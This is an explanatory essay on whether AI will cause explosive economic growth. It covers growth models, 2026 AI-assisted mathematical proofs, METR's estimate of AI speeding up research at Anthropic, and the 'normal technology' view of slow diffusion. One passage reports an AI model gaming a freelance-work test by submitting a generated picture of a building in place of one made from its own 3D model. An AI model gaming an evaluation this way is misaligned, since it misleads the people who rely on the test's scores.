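Erdil and Besiroglu estimate about a 50% chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100. They warn against high confidence because the estimate applies economic models to conditions in which nobody has tested them.

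Later work from the same side, Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, adds some of the missing obstacles to the group's growth model: uncertain investors, workers who have trouble changing jobs, and benefits of AI development that go to people other than the developers. In the adjusted model, growth still reaches 12% a year by the time AI has automated 40% of tasks.

AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* uses US government figures on what each industry buys from the others to estimate how fast a fully automated economy could grow. By this estimate, physical output would double roughly every year, even without new technology. The estimate assumes that AI able to do cognitive work could soon do physical work too, because the machinery would be relatively straightforward to build. It describes an economy in which human labour no longer limits output, so it does not show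 how long reaching that point would take.

### What separates 15% growth from 2%?

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), published by the Anthropic Institute in September, compares slow and fast growth in a single model. Anton Korinek is Anthropic's head of transformative AI economic studies, according to NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact* (2026). Jones is the economist who produced the weak-link simulations.

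Anthropic sells AI and could benefit if people expect it to transform the economy. But Korinek and colleagues present their scenarios as illustrations and do not say how likely each one is. Readers can also enter their own assumptions in an online version of the model, Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*

The table shows the main assumptions and results for the start of 2030. Without AI, the model's economy grows by 2% a year.

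| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Assumptions** | | | |
| Share of the economy's tasks that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How much of that work people use AI for | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where they use it | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI's work that it does without a person | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks for every 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |
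| **Results** | | | |
| Growth in output over the past year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Output compared with an economy without AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Several assumptions contribute to the difference. From the modest scenario to the extreme one, the share of tasks that AI can affect rises 2.5-fold, and people's use of it on those tasks triples. The gain from each use rises about 2.7-fold on the model's logarithmic scale. AI's direct effect on productivity depends on the product of all three, so it becomes about twenty times as large.

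The scenarios also require very different speeds of adoption. Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 AI could affect 14% of the economy's tasks and that people used it for a tenth of that work, or 1.4% of all work. By the start of 2030, the share of all work done with AI rises to 4% in the modest scenario and 30% in the extreme one, which is more than twenty times the mid-2026 figure. NPR also reports that the speed of adoption is a major influence on AI's economic impact.

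The model includes weak links, with σ at 0.5, but growth still reaches 15% because automation happens quickly and investors pay for much new equipment. In the extreme scenario, the economy has 56% more capital in 2030 than it would have without AI. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that investment would have to respond more strongly than past saving rates suggest. They consider this reasonable because investors worldwide can fund computing equipment, and companies can build it in a year or two.

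Faster research contributes very little to any of these results. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas is only 0.6% larger in 2030 than it would have been without AI. In the model, research gets the same share of output with AI as without it, so AI raises the research budget only by making the economy larger. Research still depends on physical tasks, and the benefits of new ideas take decades to build up.

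This result depends partly on the model having no feedback loop in which AI research improves AI itself. Korinek and colleagues have to include any such improvement in their assumptions about what AI can do, so they say that the effect of research is probably larger than their estimate. The model shows that the economy could stay slow until 2030 despite faster research in general, but it can't show what would happen if AI rapidly improved its own abilities.

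The model also can't simulate the slump that worries people who doubt there will be enough demand, in which people lose their jobs, buy less and cause further job losses. In the extreme scenario, workers' total income is only 0.5% higher than it would have been without AI, while income from capital is 81% higher. For firms to sell everything they produce, the owners of capital would have to spend or invest nearly all of their extra income.

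The 15.4% is a growth rate for a single year, the last one the scenarios cover. Cognitive work makes up about 62% of the economy's tasks in the model, and in the extreme scenario AI already does almost half of that work by then. Growth from automating cognitive work would therefore start to run out unless robots took over physical work, a possibility Korinek and colleagues leave out.

### Where do the models disagree?

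In both Jones and Tonetti's model and Erdil and Besiroglu's, growth explodes once machines can do every task. The two camps disagree about how likely that is and how quickly the economy could get there.

One difference is how much the remaining human tasks hold back everything else. Korinek and colleagues report that published estimates of σ range from below 1 to above 1. If the true value is close to 1, partial automation could raise output enormously. Erdil and Besiroglu largely avoid this issue by starting with AI that can replace human workers, whereas Jones and Tonetti start with today's tasks and automate them gradually.

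The models also differ in their assumptions about physical work, investment and demand. AI Frontiers expects robots to follow soon after capable AI, while Korinek and colleagues assume no rapid progress in robotics before 2030. Erdil and Besiroglu expect investors to pay for AI workers as long as the workers are cheap enough. Moll and Imas doubt that firms would invest so much without more buyers.

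The speed of automation may matter most. Jones and Tonetti use the same σ in both of their simulations, but growth is 2.5% in 2075 in one and almost 10% in 2040 in the other, mainly because machines improve faster in the second. Bayesian Investor, who expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, disagrees with Jones mainly because he thinks automation will come sooner and weak links will matter less. Even the slower simulation would eventually approach growth of 19% a year if the share of tasks that need people kept shrinking towards zero, but nobody alive today would be likely to see it.

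## Is AI speeding up invention yet?

All of these models depend on an assumption about how quickly machines take over people's work. For research, we can now check that assumption against results. The most striking are in mathematics, where in 2026 AI solved several problems that people had failed to solve for decades or longer.

### What did AI prove in 2026?

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that the important zeros of a function that encodes the prime numbers all lie on one line. If they do, the number of primes below any given size stays very close to its expected value. Alpöge published a four-page note and code in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, but no paper (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*).

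The code runs to about 17 million lines. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reported the next day that all 175,187 files had passed Lean's checks. A second checker, which shares no code with Lean's, also found no errors.

Alpöge chose the approach, which combined two ideas that had worked on a simpler problem, and Claude did most of the work after that. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The effort took about six weeks, and Alpöge announced the proof before he had mastered all the mathematics in it. Rubinstein has been writing a guide to the proof for human readers, with help from three AI systems. The draft of 22 November was 265 pages and left thirteen steps unproved.

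Claude had tried the problem a few months earlier with much less human direction. It failed, but Anthropic reported that it had raised the proportion of zeros known to lie on the line from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%. According to Scientific American, Claude tried 650 ideas that didn't work and had 60 other copies of itself do the vetting, while the staff did little more than encourage it. Anthropic did not expect the same techniques to lead to a full proof. The later success suggests that an expert's judgment about what to try was still valuable, though Alpöge may also have had a better model.

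The Navier–Stokes proof took far more machine labour. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) reports that about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents found it in 88 hours. If all of them ran the whole time, that is about 880,000 hours of work, or a century for one agent running nonstop. The agents proved that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

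How much of the idea came from humans is disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work. In November Buckmaster and Alpöge released their own proof that infinite speeds can arise with no outside force. AI helped them a great deal with the proof.

Three days after the Riemann proof, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026). The question, an algebraic relative of P versus NP, had been open since the late 1970s. It compares two numbers calculated from a square table, the determinant and the permanent. Both are sums of products, with one product for each way of picking one entry from every row and column. In the determinant, half the products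 are subtracted, and the cancellations allow a shortcut. The proofs show that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, and that the number of additions and multiplications needed to calculate it grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size.

Companies choose which successes to announce, so the famous proofs don't show how often AI fails. OpenAI's October release is a better guide. In *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026), Mowshowitz reports that the company gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. The model solved or made progress on 372 of them, about 9%, and OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts. The company withdrew three a day later because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch. The Xena Project, a group that promotes Lean, found that about 45% of the papers came with proofs a computer could check, which leaves people to check the rest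 themselves.

For most of these problems, people only chose a question and typed it in. No earlier research tool could do so much with so little help. But the results were proofs, not better chips or better AI, and the feedback loop that forecasters worry about depends on AI research.

### How much faster is AI research going?

The best evidence is METR's study of Anthropic, which led many forecasters to change their dates in November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people working at the company for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, staffing, training compute and the use of AI.

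METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. METR estimated that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. The difference may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

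METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, but it was guessing when it attributed "perhaps" 80% of the acceleration to AI. Lifland and colleagues derived their 1.7-times speed-up by combining that guess with a doubling in the pace of progress. If AI accounts for 80% of the doubling on a logarithmic scale, it speeds up progress by a factor of 2^0.8, or about 1.7.

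People may have caused more of the acceleration than METR supposed. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three of four measures, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. Scores for these models rose two to three times as fast as scores for other models. Human researchers developed the step-by-step technique, but it was already in wide use by October 2025, so it should have raised METR's baseline too. Even so, METR agrees that factors other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025.

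Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR took no payment for the assessment. One member of the team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague reviewed that person's work.

The estimate is also more credible because METR was not seeking a dramatic result. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

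Anthropic's own figures are similar. In August it said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, though less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same report had a central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. A company about to sell shares has a reason to exaggerate its progress, but the public wording was more modest than the private version.

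Anthropic has also set itself a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". Anthropic meets it if its models are improving at twice the fastest pace the company sustained before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In its filing to go public, the company warned that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks it already has. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study.

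### What did METR's randomised trials find?

Many things besides AI affect the pace of a whole company. A randomised trial can isolate the effect of AI because the tasks a programmer may use it for are chosen at random. METR has run two such trials with experienced open-source developers working on their own projects. The table gives the results that METR (2026) published in February.

| Trial | Effect of AI on time per task | Confidence interval |
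|---|---|---|
| February to June 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| From August 2025, 10 developers from the first trial | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| From August 2025, 47 new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

In the first trial, AI slowed the developers down, which surprised many people. The second trial covered more than 800 tasks and its results suggested a speed-up, but both of its intervals include the possibility of no effect.

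METR does not trust the second set of numbers, because too many developers were unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Of those who took part, between 30% and 50% said they held back some tasks in case they had to do them without AI. One avoided any task that would take two hours with AI but twenty without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and developers who ran several AI agents at once had trouble recording how long each task took. The trial therefore probably missed the tasks on which AI helped most, and METR thinks the true speed-up was larger.

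The developers' reluctance does not prove a large speed-up, because METR's first trial showed that people's own estimates of how much AI helps can be quite unreliable.

METR dropped the comparison group without AI from its latest trial, a pilot described in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). All participants had eight hours to speed up the same model-training program, some using Claude Opus 4.6 and others the newer Claude Fable 5. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, so it worked about 1.8 times as fast.

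This is a large difference between two models on a task that AI researchers really do. But it is a single task, and its result is easy to measure. Nobody worked without AI, so the 1.8 can't be compared with the figures in the table.

### Why doesn't faster coding mean equally fast research?

Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as before AI. In a note for METR (2026), Thomas Kwa calculated how much this could increase research output, assuming that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that extra code can partly make up for a shortage of other work. Under a standard economic formula, eight times as much code produces 8^0.5, or about 2.83, times as much research.

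The answer changes if each piece of research needs code and other work in fixed proportions. Even if writing code took no effort, the amount of research could then at most double, and researchers would have no use for more than twice as much code. An eightfold increase in code therefore means either that the proportions are flexible, as Kwa assumes, or that much of the new code is less useful than the old. One reader replied that easier coding had let a team test more product ideas without finding good ones any more often. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions.

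Evidence from ordinary companies suggests that other work does limit the gains from AI. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studied 300 million work events at 718 firms that had adopted AI coding tools at different times. Comparing early adopters with later ones showed that the tools made coding more productive, but that the gains did not fully carry through to the amount of software produced. With AI agents, the bottleneck was code review. Reviewers took longer, wrote more comments and sent a larger share of changes back for revision.

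Speed is also different from value. An AI agent that draws a chart in one minute instead of an hour makes that task sixty times faster, but it adds little value if nobody would otherwise have bothered to make the chart. METR (2026) therefore asked about speed and value separately in a survey of AI users.

Anthropic's staff surveys have the same weakness. In one from April 2026, cited by the AI Futures Project, staff reported an average fourfold speed-up. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that its staff survey provided little evidence, partly because of its sample size and question framing.

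Still, a fourfold gain in researchers' productivity is compatible with a much smaller gain in overall progress, because experiments also need chips. If computing power has two-thirds of the weight in AI research, as in the rough calculation earlier, making researchers four times as productive speeds up progress by a factor of 4^(1/3), or about 1.6. A 1.7-times speed-up would require researchers to be almost five times as productive. Lifland and colleagues similarly stress that speeding up overall progress by 1.7 times is a much bigger achievement than making each employee 1.7 times as productive. The staff survey and METR's estimate are therefore compatible, though their agreement may be a coincidence.

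### Are other sciences moving faster?

*AI in Science: Early Insights* (Codreanu and colleagues, September 2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. Nearly half used AI every day, and on average they thought it saved them almost seven hours a week. In a forty-hour week, someone who put all of that time back into research could do about a fifth more of it.

About 41% of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. We would expect this if AI makes it easier to come up with ideas but not to test them, and Codreanu and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is moving to later stages of research. The study came from Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, the first two of which sell or build AI. It also relied on scientists' own estimates, which METR's first trial gives us reason to doubt.

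Clinical trials are a harder test, because a drug has to work in patients. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024) found that 80–90% of AI-discovered molecules had succeeded in phase I, which mainly tests safety, well above the industry's historical average. In phase II, the first serious test of whether a drug works, about 40% succeeded, which is close to the average. Few drugs had reached phase II, and all of them came from older AI systems than today's. The results are consistent with AI having become good at designing molecules but not yet at the harder problem of identifying which biological process to target.

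The best-known measurement of AI's effect on discovery in materials science has been discredited. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, a 2024 working paper, reported that scientists at a large company discovered 44% more materials once they had an AI tool. In May 2025, MIT, where its author had been a student, announced that it had no confidence in the data.

### Does AI only excel where a computer can check the answer?

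The largest gains so far have come in mathematics and programming, where checking an answer can take little time and effort. In July Alpöge used Claude Fable 5 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra. Fortune (2026) reports that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard woke up to find that the result had already passed Lean's checks.

Automatic checking helps AI in two ways. During training, a developer can reward a model for every correct answer without paying anyone to mark its work. When people use the model, they can run it many times and keep only the answers that pass. If each attempt at a problem has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 500 attempts is 1 − 0.99^500, or 99.3%. A reliable checker can then pick out the correct answers. Without one, an expert has to read about a hundred wrong answers for every right one.

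Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that by the end of 2026 AI will succeed half the time at easily checked programming tasks that would take a person years or even decades, as long as the tasks need few new ideas. At 90% reliability, the tasks would be much shorter, more like hours or days.

AI does much worse when people have to judge the result. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports on a test in which AI agents do freelance projects, such as drawing floor plans, and human evaluators compare the results with a paid professional's. According to Human Progress, Claude Fable 5 did at least as well as the professional on 16.1% of projects, compared with 2.5% for the best agent when the test was launched.

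The same test shows that the judging is hard to automate. GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a building, which it had made with an image generator instead of from its own 3D model. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and calibrated it against human verdicts on older models, but it scored the newest models far too high. Training a model to score well with such a judge might teach it to produce more convincing pictures without improving the buildings it designs.

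Newer models have not closed the gap. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks that Epoch AI staff do. None met the standard the organisation expects of its employees, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch AI's capabilities index.

AI research contains both kinds of work. A computer can time a program or measure how well a model predicts text, but somebody has to decide which experiments are worth running and whether a better score will matter outside the test. In July 2026, AI agents attempted two open-ended AI research projects and handled the engineering well. Human experts rejected both of the resulting papers because the agents misjudged what was worth publishing and failed to abandon approaches that weren't working.

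METR (2026) likewise found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was a substantial improvement on tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. METR's benchmark index also measures well-specified tasks, so the doubling in pace may overstate progress on other tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI R&D are also becoming harder to measure.

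AI is therefore better at checkable work than at open-ended work, but it can improve at open-ended work too. The best score on freelance projects rose more than sixfold, though from a very low start. Progress on checkable tasks can also help with open-ended ones, for example if faster code lets researchers run more experiments. But AI's judgement would have to improve a lot before it could run a research programme as reliably as it can now search for a proof.

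### How much of invention has AI automated?

Automated invention has arrived for one kind of discovery. With almost no human help, AI can sometimes solve precisely stated mathematical problems that experts have failed to solve. Sceptics can no longer argue that AI only rearranges what people already know.

People still do essential work in AI research. METR reports that AI cannot yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". AI has very probably made research at Anthropic faster, but the size of the effect is uncertain, and no outside study has examined another developer as closely. There is no comparable evidence of faster discovery in medicine or materials.

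The largest open question is whether the speed-up compounds. Cotra calculates that if it does, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But a single improvement in tools could also produce one year at double speed, after which research would continue at the new pace. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the details of the bottlenecks METR examined, so outsiders cannot yet check that finding.

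## Will institutions set the pace, whatever AI can do?

Faster research gives companies better AI models, but a hospital or law firm has to change how it works before a better model makes much difference there. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect such changes to take decades, however quickly the models improve. They set out this forecast in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, twelve days after *AI 2027* appeared.

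Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so a "normal" technology can still have large effects. In a conference talk, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan called AI transformative "on the scale of the industrial revolution", which meets the usual definition of transformative AI. He and Kapoor disagree with the *AI 2027* team about how fast the change will come and whether people will stay in control of it.

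Some readers find the label misleading. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that when machines replaced muscle power, people could turn to mental work. If AI gradually learns to do that work too, the change would be bigger than even the Industrial Revolution.

### Four stages, each with its own speed limit

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from the laboratory to the economy into four stages. The table combines their definitions with examples and limits from slides Narayanan presented at the World Bank. In their essay, they call product development "innovation".

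| Stage | What happens | Example from programming | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers develop new AI methods | Language models | Researchers crowd around popular ideas |
| Product development | Companies build something people can use | An AI code editor | Products have to work reliably |
| Adoption | People and firms decide to use it | Individuals make simple apps with AI | Users need time to learn, and mistakes can be dangerous |
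| Diffusion | Organisations, laws and habits change to suit it | Software tailored to each user | Firms and governments reorganise slowly |

The stages also affect one another. Developers learn what to fix by watching people use a product, so slow adoption also slows product development.

This matters most where mistakes are dangerous. The program AlphaZero took a few hours to learn to play chess better than any human, by playing against itself. Developers of self-driving cars used a similar loop, in which better software let the cars drive in more realistic conditions, which produced better data for the next version. But crashes can kill, unlike lost practice games, so the developers could expand their trials only gradually, and the loop took more than two decades. *Lab vs. Life*, an analysis on the blog Second Thoughts, quotes another of the essay's examples, a tool for predicting sepsis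 that seemed accurate in its maker's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

Even where nobody's life is at risk, a business needs to know when a system will fail. If an AI agent always succeeds at the same 70% of tasks, a company can hand those tasks over, but if an agent might fail at any task three times in ten, someone has to check all its work. Narayanan found that the usual benchmarks for agents give both the same score. His team tested models that three leading companies had released over about two years, and found that accuracy had risen dramatically but reliability by only five or ten percentage points.

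Small error rates also add up over a long job. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time and never corrects its mistakes will complete fifty steps without an error only about 60% of the time.

Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that much of what an organisation knows is not written down, so developers cannot train a model on it in advance. The AI has to learn on the job, sometimes separately in each organisation, because companies guard their data and privacy laws limit what they can share.

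### What factories did with electric motors

Their main historical example is the electrification of factories. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine drove every machine through gears and belts. When electricity arrived, many owners replaced the steam engine with electric power, left everything else as it was, and gained very little.

Electricity let factory owners bring power to wherever they needed it. To benefit, they had to rearrange the whole factory around the production line, give workers more autonomy, and change how they hired and trained people. The gains didn't show up in productivity statistics until nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station opened.

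Narayanan compares those early electric engines to the AI agents that companies now advertise as "drop-in" replacements for workers. He thinks the last stage, in which organisations restructure around AI, will take decades and has barely begun even in software. Writing code was only about a third of a software engineer's work, and people still have to decide what to build and take responsibility for the result.

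The comparison probably overstates the delay. Some of those 40 years went into building power stations and making electricity cheaper, whereas most offices already have the computers and internet connections that AI needs. The example is better evidence that reorganisation is slow than that it takes 40 years.

### How has their position changed?

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor corrected readers who had come to favour their view because OpenAI's GPT-5 was a disappointment. They had never predicted that AI would stop improving. They expected its effects to be slow even if it kept improving rapidly, so neither a weak new model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about their view.

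This means the mathematical proofs of 2026 do not refute their view, but it also makes the view harder to test. Members of the *AI 2027* team asked them what the world would look like in 2027, and they answered that it would be much like 2025. They declined to describe 2035 or 2045, because they think such scenarios make sense only to people who already hold the opposing view.

They also wrote that the field was nowhere near AI that could improve itself. Even if it got there, they did not expect superintelligence to follow, because better technical design could not remove obstacles outside the laboratory. In his 2026 talk, Narayanan said the framework was correct "unless and until" there was a break with the past, for example through self-improvement. He took companies' plans to achieve this seriously, but denied that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. A new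 medical treatment, for instance, would still need clinical trials, which can take 10 to 15 years.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (10 November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announced a research organisation called STABL. They still expect people and organisations, more than AI's abilities, to set the pace. The 2025 guide said self-improvement was not central to their argument, but measuring progress towards it is now the first item on their research agenda, because they want early warning of it.

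They also put more weight on reform. If clinical trials delay new drugs, they ask how to speed up testing. Kapoor and colleagues criticise both people who treat existing institutions as fixed and people who expect superintelligence to sweep those institutions aside.

The call for reform is slightly at odds with the forecast that change will take decades. If governments can shorten drug trials, AI need not follow the pace of past technologies. Regulators authorised the first Covid vaccines within a year of scientists identifying the virus, because the need was urgent and governments paid for much of the work in advance. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that such urgency is rare, and that most institutions do not reform themselves just because they would benefit.

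### Could AI spread faster than earlier technologies?

In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's reply to the original essay, the *AI 2027* team expects AI to start improving itself within two to ten years and to become so capable that the limits Narayanan and Kapoor describe no longer matter. This mostly restates the disagreement, since Narayanan and Kapoor think the limits lie outside the AI.

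*Lab vs. Life* suggests some more specific replies. Factory owners had to reorganise work around electric motors, but AI might adapt itself to existing ways of working. Start-ups, or countries with few regulations, could also adopt AI early and take business from slower rivals, much as Uber took business from taxi firms when it disregarded taxi laws. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) found that younger and more productive firms use AI more, which gives this some support. The threat to established firms is weaker in medicine or aviation, where newcomers need the same licences.

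Companies can also copy AI workers. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has imagined Google making a million copies of AI systems as good as its best engineers, with all those engineers' unwritten knowledge. Each new human engineer has to learn how Google works, but once an AI had learned it, every copy would have that knowledge too. Copying would help much less between companies, which have reasons to keep such knowledge from one another.

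AI research can avoid most of these obstacles. A developer such as Anthropic makes the models, uses them and can reorganise its own staff around them. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI. A failed experiment wastes computing time but seldom endangers anyone. Narayanan and Kapoor could therefore be right about hospitals and courts even if AI transforms AI research within a few years.

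Even if AI models improve rapidly, the economy might not change as quickly. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* argues that companies that want to automate the economy would still have to deal with court cases, regulations, old computer systems and political opposition.

oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, objects that slow institutions tell us about institutions, not about how unusual AI is. Electricity and computers helped people think and act, but AI can do the thinking itself, so it may belong in a category of its own. That is a fair objection to the word "normal". It does not count against the economic forecast, and oliviahelens accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor are "probably closer to right than wrong" about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035.

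### How fast are people adopting AI?

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish deployment from diffusion. A company can deploy a new model to hundreds of millions of people in a day, but diffusion depends on how many of them use it, for how long and for what.

Measured by number of users, AI has spread unusually fast. The table shows early adoption in the United States. The first three figures come from a survey by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, and from their comparison of its results with older data. The last, for 1899, comes from the economic historian Paul David.

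| Technology | Time since it reached the mass market | Share using it |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI | 2 years | 40% of adults |
| Internet | 2 years | 20% of adults |
| Personal computer | 3 years | 20% of adults |
| Electric light | 17 years | 3% of homes |

People had to buy a computer or wire a house to use the older technologies, while anyone with a phone could try a chatbot for free. The comparison therefore shows that AI has the advantage of being easy to start using, but not that people have reorganised their lives around it.

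Narayanan and Kapoor also dismiss a popular chart showing that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months. They argue that it counts curious early users, and that the number of users had only doubled a year later. But the slowdown did not last, and OpenAI reported more than 800 million weekly users in October 2025 and 1.2 billion in September 2026.

Their better argument concerns how much people use AI. In August 2024, 40% of adults used it, but for only 0.5–3.5% of all work hours. If AI made workers a quarter more productive in those hours, the whole economy would gain about 0.1–0.9%. And almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason step by step, fewer than 1% of users chose them on any given day. OpenAI then made ChatGPT select the model automatically, and use of the reasoning models rose dramatically. Users had been slow to change their habits, but in this case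 a better product quickly solved the problem.

More recent estimates of how intensively AI is used range from 1.4% of all work (Korinek and colleagues) to 5.7% of work tasks (Todd's comparison of forecasts). David found that electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power in American factories in 1899, 17 years after Edison's station opened. If the higher estimate is right, AI reached a similar share of its potential work in about three years.

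Surveys of people may also miss some of the heaviest AI use. oliviahelens points out that they leave out companies that connect AI directly to their own software. The surveys also count an employee's hours but not those of the AI agents working for that employee.

Revenue includes such use. By July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had reached a combined revenue of $100 billion a year, which is extraordinary for such young companies but still less than 0.1% of world output.

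### Are firms changing how they work?

The US Census Bureau regularly asks a large sample of businesses whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that 3.7% said in September 2023 that they had used it to produce goods or services, and about 10% said so by late 2025. The bureau then widened the question to cover any business function, so later figures are not comparable with earlier ones. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* shows that the share on the new question rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early autumn 2026.

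Larger firms are further ahead. *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (Willison, 2026) reports that 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees use AI. If the overall share kept rising at the same pace, half of American businesses would be using AI by late 2029, about seven years after ChatGPT appeared. However, a firm counts as a user even if only one employee asked a chatbot one question.

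Health care is a good test because Narayanan and Kapoor expect safety concerns to slow adoption there. In the Kent Applied figures, 27.6% of health and social care businesses use AI, slightly more than average, but the figure doesn't distinguish between uses. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, often for tasks like transcribing notes. Only about 12% asked it for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

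So far, firms report few effects. In the Census Bureau's survey from November 2025 to February 2026, 95.7% said AI had not changed how many people they employed, and the rest were split almost evenly between increases and cuts. Yotzov and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Although 69% of their firms used AI, nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives themselves used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week.

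The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or just under half a percentage point a year. That is much closer to the normal-technology view than to explosive growth. But most of them answered before the advances of mid-2026, and people whose firms have barely changed may be poor judges of how quickly those firms could change.

Software companies show what faster change might look like. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026) describes translating a program of about 535,000 lines into another programming language in 11 days, with one engineer supervising Claude. GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent in about three and a half months, according to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, November 2026). The project's lead engineer estimated that this would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

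These projects are the best evidence that AI can help with its own adoption, because outdated software is one thing that stops companies from using it. But rewriting software suits AI unusually well, because engineers can check the new program against the old one. Outdated software can also survive for reasons that have little to do with the cost of writing code. Narayanan and Kapoor's example is air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the enormous cost of failing to modernise. Even if AI wrote a replacement in a week, regulators, airlines and controllers would still have to agree on it and switch over while planes were in the air.

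## Can the inputs to AI training keep growing past 2030?

Slow institutions can delay the use of AI, but progress in AI itself could also slow. Developers have made better models partly by using several times more computing power each year, which takes more chips, electricity, data, money and staff. The American economy grows by only about 5% a year, even counting inflation. Spending on AI can't grow much faster than that forever, because it would eventually take up the whole economy.

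If spending on AI kept growing at its current rate, it would become implausibly large around 2030. The next few years will therefore test the AI forecasts unusually early.

### Why might this decade be decisive?

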